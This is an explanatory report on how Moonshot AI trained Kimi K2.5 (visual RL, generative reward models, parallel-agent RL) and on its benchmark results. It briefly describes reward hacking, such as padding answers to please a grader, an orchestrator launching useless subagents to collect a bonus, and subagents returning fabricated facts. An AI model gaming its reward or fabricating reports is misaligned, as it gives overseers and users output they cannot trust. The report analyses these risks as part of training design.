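| Training | Held-out problems, as text | Held-out problems, as images | Random sample, as text | Random sample, as images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9 | 12.3 | 35.9 | 35.4 |
| Text versions | 39.9 | 17.3 | 37.4 | 36.4 |
| Image versions | 41.1 | 20.4 | 39.8 | 39.1 |
| Both | 39.2 | 18.0 | 39.2 | 36.9 |

Training on images raised the text scores slightly more than training on text did. The difference is about 1.1 points on the held-out problems, or three to four problems out of 309. It is 2.4 points on the random sample, which in one version the researchers did not select for difficulty.

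One of their problems suggests how a picture might help. Given the coordinates of four points, A, B, C and D, the model must find the smallest possible total distance from them to a fifth point. With the diagram, the model found the exact answer, $3\sqrt{2} + 2\sqrt{5} \approx 8.71$. The best point is where the lines AC and BD cross, which is easy to see in a drawing. With only the text, the model searched through possible locations and estimated 8.74. After training with a method designed to transfer reasoning between the diagram and text-only versions, it also found the exact answer from the text.

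This is good evidence that visual RL can improve reasoning in text within one subject. The image and text versions contained the same kind of geometry, whereas MMLU-Pro covers many subjects. Image training also did worse than text training on MathVerse, another test of mathematics with diagrams, where it lowered the score from 41.2 to 39.2 while text training raised it to 45.4.

In *VisualSphinx*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found transfer between less similar tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 10,000 puzzles. In most of them, the model saw four pictures that follow a rule and had to choose the next one from four others. Its scores on four text-only mathematics tests rose by 1.4 to 3.3 points. The largest gain, on the 2025 AIME, was one question out of 30. They ran each training setup once and had no text-only control, so this is weaker evidence than the geometry experiment.

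The strongest evidence against a general benefit comes from *Vision-SR1*, in which Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen2.5-VL models on about 47,000 visual questions in mathematics, science and general image understanding. In the comparison below, the reward depended only on the answer, as in Moonshot's visual RL.

| Text-only test | 3B before | 3B after | 7B before | 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
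| MMLU-Pro | 34.3 | 47.7 | 33.4 | 53.4 |
| SuperGPQA (many academic subjects) | 15.1 | 23.1 | 17.1 | 26.7 |
| GSM8K | 78.5 | 82.2 | 86.0 | 85.5 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 65.2 | 66.0 | 73.4 | 68.2 |

The larger model's score on MATH-500 fell by 5.2 points, or about 26 of its 500 problems. Li, Yu and colleagues conclude that multimodal RL harms mathematical reasoning in text, although their smaller model improved slightly. They reduced the drop by adding a second reward for describing the image well enough that the question could be answered from the description alone. With this reward, the larger model scored 70.8 on MATH-500 and 87.6 on GSM8K.

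The 20-point rise on MMLU-Pro does not necessarily mean that the model gained knowledge. The larger model started below the smaller one, which suggests that it knew many of the answers but did not reason long enough or write them in the expected form. RL can correct either problem quickly. Scores also depend on the test setup. Feng and colleagues measured the same Qwen model at 64.4 on MATH-500 before training, while Li, Yu and colleagues measured it at 73.4. That 9-point gap is larger than the effect of visual RL on MATH-500 in either experiment.

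A model's earlier training may explain part of the disagreement. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) reports that multimodal RL mainly improves perception in models that have already had strong fine-tuning on text. In models without it, multimodal RL brings modest gains on both images and text. K2.5 had extensive text fine-tuning, so this result would suggest little further gain on text.

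Some transfer is plausible, however, because text and images pass through the same language model in K2.5. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that RL consistently changed the middle and later layers of the language model. RL improved reasoning, and the connection between vision and reasoning, more than it improved perception in general. Keeping those layers fixed removed the gains from RL.

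Images may also change how a model organises information. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), researchers trained a model on a synthetic text task with up to eight objects, then on images alone. On text inputs longer than those it had trained on, the model averaged 69.5% accuracy, compared with 37.2% without the image training. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that removing a vision-related direction from a model's internal vectors made it worse at text-only navigation tasks but not at logic tasks. If K2.5 works similarly, the benefit of images should be clearest on spatial problems described in words, which Moonshot didn't test separately.

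Visual RL therefore probably didn't harm K2.5's general knowledge, and the gain on MMLU-Pro is probably real. It isn't known whether the same amount of text-only RL would have produced a smaller gain.

### Recycled answers and joint training

Moonshot also used visual RL to produce training data. In a method called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, it saved good answers, with their reasoning and tool calls, and fine-tuned on them. For example, if the model solves a chart problem in five of eight attempts, Moonshot can keep one or more of the five and discard the rest.

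This helps with the shortage of good visual examples that had led Moonshot to fine-tune on text alone. The model generates the new examples itself, so they match what it can do. They can still contain mistakes, because a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning or a lucky guess. Moonshot doesn't explain how it filtered the examples or how many it kept.

The next stage was joint RL on text and images. Moonshot grouped the tasks by ability, such as knowledge, reasoning, coding and acting as an agent, whereas many developers train separate specialists for text and vision. The reasoning group, for example, might contain both a logic puzzle in words and a geometry problem with a diagram. Moonshot refers to "domain experts" that learn from both kinds of input, but it doesn't say whether these were separate models or, if so, how it combined them into K2.5.

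Moonshot claims this arrangement ensures that improvements learned from one kind of input carry over to the other, but doesn't compare it with grouping by input type. *Magistral* (2025), a report from the French company Mistral, provides some independent support for transfer from text to images. Mistral used RL on text alone to train models that could already process images. Scores rose by 5 points on MMMU and by 12 on the version of MMMU-Pro that presents the whole question as an image.

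But "ensures" is too strong, because mixing the two kinds of input doesn't guarantee the best result. In the experiment by Ye, Qu and colleagues, the model trained on both versions did worse in all four columns of the table than the one trained only on images. Their base model could solve 42.5% of the training problems in both versions. Ordinary RL raised this to 53.6%, and their own method raised it to 60.7% by using whichever version the model handled best to guide its answers to the others. Moonshot's training was far larger and more varied, so mixing may have worked better there.

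### Generative reward models

Many tasks have no single correct answer. A program can check that a website loads and its buttons work, but not whether it looks good or suits the request. Moonshot judges such qualities with generative reward models (GRMs), which are language models that grade an answer against written criteria.

K2 had already graded its own open-ended responses in this way. For K2.5, Moonshot extended the method to coding agents, search agents and agents that produce finished work such as documents or web pages, including tasks with images. The criteria include helpfulness, relevance, appropriate detail, visual quality and how closely the response follows instructions. Where a program can also check the result, Moonshot adds the GRM's grade to that check.

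The grades are finer than pass or fail, so the model can still learn when every attempt works. If eight websites all pass the automatic checks but a GRM grades their design from 0.4 to 0.9, training can favour the higher-graded ones.

A language model's judgement is also easier to exploit than a fixed rule, so there is more risk of reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to raise its reward without doing the task better. For example, if a grader tends to prefer long answers, training makes the answers longer whether or not the extra text is useful. Moonshot tries to limit this by using several alternative sets of criteria, adapted to different kinds of task. Padding might earn a high grade for thoroughness but a low one for giving the right amount of detail.

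Using several sets of criteria makes it harder to exploit a weakness in any one set, but it wouldn't remove a bias in the grading model. For example, the grading model could overrate confident but wrong answers under every set. Moonshot doesn't publish its criteria, identify the grading model or report how often the model's grades agree with people's.

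## Training the model to direct parallel agents

K2 Thinking could make hundreds of tool calls in a row, but only one at a time. K2.5 can also work as what Moonshot calls an Agent Swarm, in which an orchestrator agent divides a task among subagents that work at the same time. Moonshot trained it to do this with Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL), which combines K2.5's usual RL objective with a different reward.

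### The limits of a single agent

Moonshot AI's help page *Agent Swarm Capabilities* gives the example of finding the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches. If each niche takes ten searches and page visits, a single agent needs 1,000 steps. At ten seconds per step, that takes almost three hours, although researching one niche doesn't depend on the results for another.

The agent also runs out of space in its input window, because everything it reads stays there. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the whole task adds 2 million, nearly eight times K2.5's window of 262,144. The agent can delete old results to make room, but it may need them later. A subagent has its own window and returns only one message. If 100 subagents each return 300 tokens, the orchestrator reads only 30,000 tokens.

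According to Moonshot AI, the idea for Agent Swarm came from a team member's attempt in June 2025 to have Kimi collect stock market information every day. After writing about 100 lines of rules, she realised she was building a multi-agent system by hand. Moonshot wanted the model to learn when and how to divide a task, rather than have a developer write a program that divides it in a fixed way.

### The orchestrator's two extra tools

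The orchestrator can search the web, open pages and run code, like an ordinary agent. It also has two tools for managing subagents. `create_subagent` gives a new subagent a name and a system prompt describing its role, and `assign_task` sends a task to an existing subagent. The orchestrator can assign many tasks at once and reuse the same role, so one description of a "creator researcher" could serve all 100 niches.

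In an example from the technical report *Kimi K2.5*, a user asks for a web page with a timeline of 24 hours of play from the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, recorded in 32 files. The orchestrator creates a subagent for each file. Each subagent extracts frames from its video, examines them and saves notes on the main events. The orchestrator reads the notes, launches nine more subagents to cut out short clips, and builds the page. A single agent could fit at most 4,096 frames of 448 by 448 pixels in its context window, or one for every 21 seconds of play, and would have no room left for reasoning.

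The model's written reasoning refers to a file with instructions to use parallel subagents for large videos, so the model didn't choose this division entirely by itself.

### Why the subagents stay frozen

K2.5's RL objective gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, which creates a credit-assignment problem when there are several agents. Suppose three subagents return correct facts and a fourth returns a fabricated one. If the orchestrator ignores the fabrication and answers correctly, training all the agents on the result would reinforce the fabrication. If the orchestrator uses it and answers wrongly, training would discourage the three correct reports.

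PARL avoids this by training only the orchestrator. The subagents run on fixed checkpoints from earlier in K2.5's training, and the orchestrator receives their reports like search results. The loss leaves out the tokens the subagents wrote. Freezing the subagents also prevents updates to them from breaking instructions that worked in the previous round of training. To save computation, Moonshot began with small subagents and switched to larger ones later.

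The orchestrator's reward still depends partly on luck, because it can lose that reward when a subagent fails at a sensible task. More importantly, the subagents don't learn to write better reports or flag uncertainty. The orchestrator also trains with weaker subagents than it will later direct. In Moonshot's tests the subagents ran on K2.5, so the orchestrator may have divided tasks more finely than these stronger subagents needed.

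In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of freezing on a model with 124 billion parameters. They compared three kinds of RL on BrowseComp, all starting from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. In the third kind, a separate language model with access to the correct answer labelled each subagent's report as helpful, neutral or harmful. These labels prevented helpful reports from receiving a negative advantage and harmful reports from receiving a positive one.

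| Training | BrowseComp score | Helpful reports | Harmful reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 72.5 | 27.1% | 12.9% |
| RL on the main agent, subagents frozen | 70.4 | 27.4% | 11.2% |
| RL on all agents, same credit for all | 71.0 | 21.2% | 13.8% |
| RL on all agents, credit filtered by label | 73.5 | 31.5% | 9.9% |

The third row supports Moonshot's concern. Giving all agents the same credit made helpful reports rarer and harmful ones slightly more common. The last row suggests that developers can solve the problem without freezing the subagents, if they have a reliable way to judge each report. The evidence on accuracy is weaker because BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so the difference between two scores in this range has a standard error of up to about 1.8 points. The version with frozen subagents also lacked PARL's extra rewards and its limit on steps, so this was not a test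 of PARL as a whole.

In *WideSeek-R1*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model as both lead agent and subagent at the same time, giving every agent the same credit. Its score rose from 31.2 to 40.0 on WideSearch, where agents fill in large tables from the web. They then put the untrained model back into one role at a time. A trained lead agent with untrained subagents gained about as much as the reverse, and training both gave the best result. This suggests that freezing the subagents can lose much of the possible improvement. But a 4-billion-parameter subagent has far more to learn about searching than one based on K2.5. Swapping in the untrained model after training also doesn't show how well a lead agent would do if trained with frozen subagents from the start.

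The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes PARL as freezing the subagents first and later training all the agents jointly. Moonshot's report doesn't mention a joint training stage.

### A reward with three parts

For a task $x$ and a solution $y$, the orchestrator's reward is

$$r_{\text{PARL}}(x,y) = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}(x,y).$$

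The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, measures how well the orchestrator solved the task. The other two are temporary aids, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set their weights.

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, to counter what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator goes back to working alone. Suppose that, early in training, the orchestrator solves 60% of tasks alone but only 50% when it divides them, because it divides them badly. If training rewarded only success, it would steer the orchestrator away from subagents before it had learned to use them. If using subagents earned an extra 0.2, the divided attempts would earn an average reward of 0.7 and the others 0.6, so training would favour dividing tasks while the orchestrator learned to do it better.

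The orchestrator can collect that bonus by launching subagents with nothing useful to do, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The second term, $r_{\text{finish}}$, rewards the orchestrator when subagents complete their assigned subtasks. If the orchestrator launches 50 subagents on vague or impossible tasks and only 10 finish, the finish rate is 20%.

A finish rate is a better safeguard than a count of finished subtasks. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) compared the two as bonuses for delegation in a different system. The model launched more and more subagents on easy, unnecessary subtasks when rewarded for the count, but training stayed stable with the rate. A high rate still doesn't prove that the subtasks are useful, since 50 subagents could all finish by looking up the same capital city. In PARL, such subagents might still earn the first bonus. Moonshot doesn't give the formula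 for either bonus, so it's unclear how well they work together.

Both weights fall to zero during training, after which dividing a task raises the reward only if it leads to a better result within the step limit. Moonshot reports that accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose steadily during training, but it doesn't show a run without the bonuses or say how quickly they faded. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* concludes that the missing details make PARL hard to reproduce.

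The training tasks also favoured parallel work. Some required searching many independent sources, and others required several lines of reasoning that came together only at the end. Moonshot also had the model analyse long documents and download many files. The prompts didn't tell the model to use subagents, but a single agent would have had trouble finishing within the limit.

### Counting critical steps

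Moonshot sets that limit in critical steps, which approximate how long a task takes when subagents work in parallel. It divides a task into stages. In stage $t$, the orchestrator takes $m_t$ steps, usually one, and subagent $i$ takes $s_{t,i}$. The orchestrator has to wait for the slowest subagent, so only the largest number counts. Added up over all stages, the number of critical steps $C$ is

$$C = \sum_t \big(m_t + \max_i s_{t,i}\big).$$

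Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to plan, one to launch four subagents, and one to write the answer. The subagents need 10, 12, 8 and 30 steps. The task then takes $1 + (1 + 30) + 1 = 33$ critical steps, although the orchestrator and subagents take 63 steps in total. If the orchestrator splits the longest subtask between two subagents that take 15 steps each, the number of critical steps falls to 18.

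| Plan | Steps by each subagent | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | none | 62 | 62 |
| Four subagents | 10, 12, 8, 30 | 33 | 63 |
| Longest subtask split in two | 10, 12, 8, 15, 15 | 18 | 63 |
| Longest subtask done twice | 10, 12, 8, 30, 30 | 33 | 93 |

With a limit of 40 critical steps, the single agent would run out, while all three plans with subagents would fit. The measure therefore rewards an even division of work, but it doesn't penalise waste. In the last row, the duplicate subagent adds 30 steps of computation but no critical steps.

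Critical steps also measure time only roughly, because a quick search and a ten-minute program run each count as one step. Dividing a task can add work, for instance if both halves require the same background reading.

The quality of the subagents' reports may also affect the number of critical steps. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the average rose from 403 to 422 per question after RL with frozen subagents, but fell to 244 after RL with filtered credit. Neither version received a reward for speed. Wu and colleagues suggest that better reports reduce the need for follow-up searches, though they didn't measure this directly.

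### Gains over a single agent

Moonshot tested the swarm on BrowseComp, WideSearch and an unpublished in-house test, which includes open-ended web research, bulk downloads, reading more than 100 documents, and writing texts of more than 100,000 words.

| Test | K2.5, one agent | K2.5 Agent Swarm | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 | 17.8 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 | 6.3 |
| In-house test | 41.6 | 58.3 | 16.7 |

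The BrowseComp score is slightly above the 77.9 that Moonshot lists for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. The large gain on the in-house test is less surprising because Moonshot designed that test's tasks to suit parallel work.

Most of the gain on BrowseComp disappears against a stronger baseline. The single agent that scored 60.6 had no way to manage its context window, and a question counted as failed if the window overflowed. With a simple method called discard-all, which clears the agent's history when it gets too long, a single K2.5 agent scored 74.9. That reduces the swarm's lead to 3.5 points, so clearing the history achieves about 80% of the swarm's original gain. The remaining lead is probably real but modest. It amounts to about 44 questions, or roughly twice its standard error, and each score comes from a single run.

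Moonshot doesn't report discard-all results for WideSearch or the in-house test. The single agent had no context management on WideSearch either, so part of that 6.3-point gain may come from avoiding context overflow.

The swarm seems to be faster than discard-all. Moonshot AI says the swarm needed about 40% fewer critical steps on BrowseComp. On the page with that figure, the company also reports accuracies of 15.9% for a single agent and 33.3% for the swarm. These are far below the scores in the technical report, and the page doesn't explain the difference.

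On WideSearch, Moonshot compared how long the swarm and a single agent took to reach a given score. The swarm was 3 times as fast for a target of 30% and 4.5 times as fast for 70%. As the target rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time increased from 1.8 to more than 7 times a reference time, while the swarm's increased from 0.6 to 1.6 times.

It isn't clear whether Moonshot measured these times with a clock. The technical report calls them execution times, but the launch post, also titled *Kimi K2.5*, describes a 3- to 4.5-fold reduction in critical steps, "translating to" a similar saving in time. Either way, the speedup is far less than 100-fold, even though K2.5 can use up to 100 subagents, because the orchestrator still has to plan, wait for the slowest subagent and combine the reports.

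### The computation behind the gains

Moonshot doesn't report how many tokens or total steps the swarm used, so its results don't show whether the swarm is more efficient than a single agent or just does more work. The limits on BrowseComp left room for a lot of work, with up to 15 steps for the orchestrator and 100 for each subagent. The later K2.6 version can use up to 300 subagents, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, and its swarm tasks use several times as many credits as ordinary agent tasks, according to the help page.

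In *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026), a physics study, token use rose with the number of agents. Swarms of five agents used 173 to 271 million tokens, and swarms of 48 used 936 to 979 million. The larger swarms reached better final results in less time, but for the same number of tokens, their results were worse than those of isolated agents.

*E³-Orch* (2026) trained an orchestrator with a reward for using fewer tokens. Removing that reward increased token use by 24% to 82% but had only a small effect on performance. PARL's reward has no such term, so K2.5's orchestrator may well launch more subagents than it needs.

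There is some evidence that dividing a task helps even at equal cost. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared a swarm directed by Claude Haiku 4.5 with a single Haiku 4.5 agent that had the same budget and could keep revising its answers until the money ran out. The swarm did better on three of four tasks. In long-form writing, it scored 40.5, compared with 31.3 for the single agent and 26.2 for a single agent without the extra budget. However, the swarm could also assign subtasks to five other models, so some of its advantage may have come from the models' different strengths.

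Gao and colleagues also tested K2.5 as an orchestrator. It kept more subagents running at once than any of the nine other models, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash saved more time with fewer. K2.5's average score over eight tasks was 32.8, the second lowest of the ten models. It came second in diagnosing software failures and in a treasure hunt that required subagents with different roles, but second to last on 50 tasks from WideSearch, with a score of 12.1.

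This doesn't contradict Moonshot's WideSearch score of 79.0, because the conditions were very different. The orchestrator couldn't search or answer anything itself, part of the task was hidden from it, and its subagents were mostly small, cheap models instead of copies of K2.5. But it suggests that PARL taught K2.5 to work in parallel more reliably than it taught it to divide work well among unfamiliar subagents. Training with a wider range of subagents might help. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) does this to a limited extent, training a small model to divide mathematics problems among three larger ones, including a specialist in code.

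## Tests of the released model (from January 2026)

Moonshot released K2.5 on 27 January 2026. Six days later it published the technical report, which compares the finished model with its rivals on more than 40 tests.

### What Moonshot released

The released weights are from the finished model, after all post-training. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that K2.5's code was available on Hugging Face, but that doesn't include Moonshot's training code. The European Open Source AI Index, in its entry *Kimi K2.5*, found no code in the model's GitHub repository and no base weights, although Moonshot had published base weights for K2. Outsiders therefore can't test K2.5 as it was after joint training or after fine-tuning on text.

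The weights come with a modified MIT licence. The standard MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the software if they keep the copyright notice. Moonshot adds one condition, which a commenter quotes in the Hacker News discussion *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*. A commercial product or service that uses the model, or a modified version of it, must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5" if it has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month. Moonshot's licence file for K2 on Hugging Face has the same condition with the name "Kimi K2".

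Most companies will never reach either threshold, so the hardware is the bigger obstacle. The download is about 595 gigabytes, even though Moonshot stores the weights at four bits each, as it did for K2 Thinking. Holding the model in memory takes at least eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. Moonshot also sells API access at $0.60 per million input tokens and $3.00 per million output tokens, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce*.

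### Moonshot's scores

The table gives six results, in percent, from Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5*. An asterisk marks a score that Moonshot measured itself because it found no published one. The last column shows the best open-weight rival that Moonshot lists: DeepSeek-V3.2 for SWE-Bench Verified and Qwen3-VL-235B for the others.

| Test | K2.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Open-weight rival |
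|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 78.5 | 74.0 | 79.5* | 81.0 | 69.3 |
| MathVision | 84.2 | 77.1* | 83.0 | 86.1* | 74.6 |
| OCRBench | 92.3 | 86.5* | 80.7* | 90.3* | 87.5 |
| LVBench | 75.9 | 57.3 | – | 73.5* | 63.6 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 63.3 | 66.3 | 8.6* | 20.7* | 38.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 76.8 | 80.9 | 80.0 | 76.2 | 73.1 |

The first three tests, which also appeared in Moonshot's plots of visual RL, cover university subjects, mathematics with diagrams, and reading text in images. LVBench consists of questions about very long videos. In OSWorld-Verified, the model completes everyday tasks on a computer, working from screenshots and responding with clicks and keystrokes. In Moonshot's setup, it could take up to 100 steps and had access to the last three screenshots. In SWE-Bench Verified, the model is given a real software project and a bug report, and hidden tests check whether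 its change fixes the bug.

These scores compare K2.5 with models from late 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, reports a score of 89.6% on SWE-Bench Verified for a later model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview. That is 13 points above K2.5's score, but CAISI's scores on this test tend to be lower than other testers', so the real advance since January was probably larger.

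K2.5 was clearly the strongest open-weight model for images and video in Moonshot's comparison. It beat Qwen3-VL-235B on all 20 visual tests for which Moonshot lists both. It was roughly level with the best closed models. Of the 21 image and video results Moonshot lists, counting ZeroBench with and without tools separately, K2.5 had the highest score on nine, Gemini 3 Pro on nine and GPT-5.2 on two, and K2.5 and GPT-5.2 tied on one. K2.5 did best at reading documents and at long videos. It was much weaker on BabyVision, a test of basic visual skills, where it scored 36.5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7.

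The model also scored lower on questions with images than on text-only questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Without tools, it correctly answered 31.5% of the text-only questions and 21.3% of those with images. With search and code, the scores rose to 51.8% and 39.8%. The image questions may be harder, so the gap alone doesn't show a weakness in vision.

### Problems with the comparison

Moonshot itself measured 43 of the 61 visual scores it lists for the three closed models. It says it tested them under the same conditions as K2.5, which is better than copying numbers from tests run in different ways. But a developer knows how to make its own model perform well and has less reason to look for the best settings for a competitor's.

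Moonshot reports that about 10% of GPT-5.2's runs on visual tests returned nothing even after three retries. It counted these runs as wrong and says GPT-5.2's scores may be too low as a result. ARC Prize, an organisation that tests models on abstract puzzles, also marks tasks as incorrect when a model doesn't produce full output, according to the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. This rule makes sense for a user who needs an answer every time, but it mixes the reliability of the service with the ability of the model.

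A rough correction shows how much this could matter. Suppose exactly 10% of runs were empty on every test, and GPT-5.2 would have done as well on those questions as on the rest. Its score would then be

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{reported score}}{0.9}.$$

On MathVista, another test of mathematics with images, this adjustment raises GPT-5.2's score from 82.8 to 92.0, above K2.5's 90.1. On OCRBench, it raises the score from 80.7 to 89.7, still below K2.5's 92.3. K2.5 leads GPT-5.2 on nine visual results where Moonshot measured GPT-5.2's score, and the adjustment would erase six of those leads. It is probably too generous to GPT-5.2, since a model is more likely to fail on questions that need very long reasoning, and GPT-5.2 might have got many of those wrong anyway. Still, small leads over GPT-5.2 in the visual part of the table are very weak evidence that K2.5 is better.

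Some other scores look too low to be a fair measure of ability. Gemini 3 Pro scores 57.2 on InfoVQA, a test of questions about infographics, but 90.3 on OCRBench and 88.5 on a test of reading documents. An unexpected answer format could explain this. Moonshot had that problem on LongBench v2, where GPT-5.2 often wrote free-form answers instead of choosing an option, so Moonshot switched it to a lower reasoning setting, at which it followed the format. On OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, GPT-5.2 scores 8.6 and Gemini 3 Pro scores 20.7, which may also reflect Moonshot's setup more than the models' ability. Claude's 66.3 comes from a published result and is the more useful comparison.

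In two places, the report's text makes K2.5 look better than its table does. One is the discussion of ZeroBench, a set of 100 very hard visual questions. Moonshot writes that K2.5's scores of 9% without tools and 11% with them are "substantially ahead of competing models". But in the table, GPT-5.2 also scores 9% without tools and Gemini 3 Pro scores 8%, and with tools Gemini 3 Pro leads with 12%. With 100 questions, a score of 9% has a standard error of almost 3 points, so these differences are too small to rank the models.

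The other is BrowseComp, where Moonshot compares K2.5's score of 74.9 with discard-all context management to Claude Opus 4.5's 37.0 without context management. With context management, Claude scores 57.8 in the same table and DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 67.6. K2.5 still leads, but by 7 points over DeepSeek-V3.2 rather than the 38 in Moonshot's comparison.

K2.5 can reason before it answers (thinking mode) or answer directly, and its best scores on the software benchmark SWE-Bench Verified came without thinking. Moonshot used its own test program, with a small set of tools and instructions written for this kind of task, and averaged five runs. Moonshot doesn't explain why thinking mode didn't help.

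### Why the scores don't identify the cause of a gain

K2.5 differs from K2 Thinking in its pretraining, fine-tuning and RL, and a final score measures all of these changes together.

Take SWE-Bench Verified, where the score rose from 71.3 for K2 Thinking to 76.8 for K2.5. Suppose only two things had changed, the extra code in pretraining and the RL on coding tasks. Working out what each contributed would take four models:

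| | No extra code | Extra code |
|---|---|---|
| No new RL | 71.3 | ? |
| New RL | ? | 76.8 |

If extra code alone gave 76 and RL alone gave 72, the code would explain most of the improvement, and if the scores were reversed, RL would. Neither might help much alone, for example if RL can only strengthen skills that the model first learned from the extra code. The two known scores are consistent with all of these cases. The real comparison involves many more than two changes, and one of them isn't a change in training, since K2 Thinking always reasons before it answers and K2.5 took the test without doing so.

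Visual tests don't even have a starting score, because K2 Thinking couldn't take images. K2.5's 92.3 on OCRBench shows that the whole procedure produced a model that reads text in images very well, but not how much of that ability came from joint training and how much from RL. Moonshot's plots help here because they follow one model through visual RL, and they suggest that RL added roughly 15 points.

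Comparisons with other companies' models are even weaker evidence about the training method. K2.5 leads Qwen3-VL-235B by about 10 points on MMMU-Pro, but this is not clear support for early fusion, because both teams added images to a language model that they had already trained on text. K2.5 also has more than four times as many parameters and trained on several times as many tokens after images were added. Either difference could account for the lead.

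With intermediate checkpoints, anyone with enough hardware could have run the same tests on the model after joint training, after text-only fine-tuning and after visual RL. Those tests would have shown when each ability appeared, though not what a different method would have achieved.

### Independent capability tests

On the day of the release, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked K2.5 as the best open-weight model on its Intelligence Index, a combined score over several tests, in an article titled *Kimi K2.5*. Only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ranked higher. The company's later page, *Kimi K2.5 (Reasoning) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, gives an index score of 47.

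Artificial Analysis measured K2.5 at 75% on MMMU-Pro, while Moonshot reports 78.5%. Differences in prompts or in how a program extracts the answers can easily cause a gap of this size. The ranking was similar in both, with Artificial Analysis finding K2.5 slightly behind Gemini 3 Pro and about level with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. This independently supports the claim that K2.5 was close to the best closed models on questions about images, at least on this test.

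Artificial Analysis also runs GDPval-AA, in which models do office work, such as preparing a presentation or an analysis, with access to the web and a command line. Each model gets an Elo rating, and the difference between two models' ratings gives the share of comparisons each is expected to win. K2.5 was rated 1309, behind only models from OpenAI and Anthropic. At that rating, it was expected to win 66% of comparisons with GLM-4.7, the previous open-weight leader.

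K2.5 used about 82 million reasoning tokens on the index, 14% fewer than K2 Thinking, which used about 95 million. Moonshot's own figures, which covered different tests, showed a similar drop of 16%. Running the index on K2.5 cost $371, less than a quarter of the cost for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 but more than five times the cost for DeepSeek-V3.2.

K2.5 was weaker on factual knowledge. On a test that rewards a model for declining questions it can't answer, its hallucination rate was 64%, down from 74% for K2 Thinking. Artificial Analysis calls this comparatively low, but K2.5 still usually made up an answer when it should have declined. Moonshot's own results also show this weakness, with K2.5 scoring 36.9 on SimpleQA Verified and Gemini 3 Pro scoring 72.1.

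Epoch AI also combines results from more than 45 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *Kimi K2* page gives a score of 141 to the original K2, the model Moonshot started from before adding long reasoning and image input.

The US government's CAISI evaluated K2 Thinking in November 2025. Three of its tests overlap with Moonshot's, which gives an idea of how much scores can differ when someone other than the developer runs the tests.

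| Test of K2 Thinking | Moonshot | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 71.3 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 84.6 | 89.3 |
| GPQA | 84.5 | 83.8 |

The large gap is on the agent task, where CAISI attributes its low scores to differences in instructions, tools and the number of tokens a model may use. CAISI's setup was difficult for every model, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored only 63.0. K2.5 would probably also score well below 76.8 in that setup, but this would not mean that Moonshot had exaggerated, because scores from different testers are much less comparable than scores from the same tester.

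CAISI concluded that K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released, but only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 and behind the leading American models.

Public tests also carry a risk of contamination, and Moonshot's report describes no check for it. CAISI's later evaluation of another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, shows why hidden tests are valuable. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included two whose questions aren't public, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. In PortBench, a model rewrites a program in another programming language. In ARC-AGI-2, it solves puzzles by working out a rule from a few examples.

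| Test | Questions public? | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | yes | 91 | 90 | 1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | yes | 79 | 74 | 5 |
| PortBench | no | 60 | 44 | 16 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | no | 63 | 46 | 17 |

V4 Pro was about two months behind the best American models on DeepSeek's own selection of tests, but CAISI estimated the lag at about eight months. Leaked questions are only one possible reason for the difference, because the hidden tests also measure different skills. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), even the 120 hidden "semi-private" tasks of ARC-AGI-2 carry some risk of leaking, because they have passed through commercial APIs.

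Nearly all the tests in Moonshot's table are public, so the gap between K2.5 and the closed models could have been larger than the table suggests. Still, none of this shows that K2.5's scores are inflated.

### Safety

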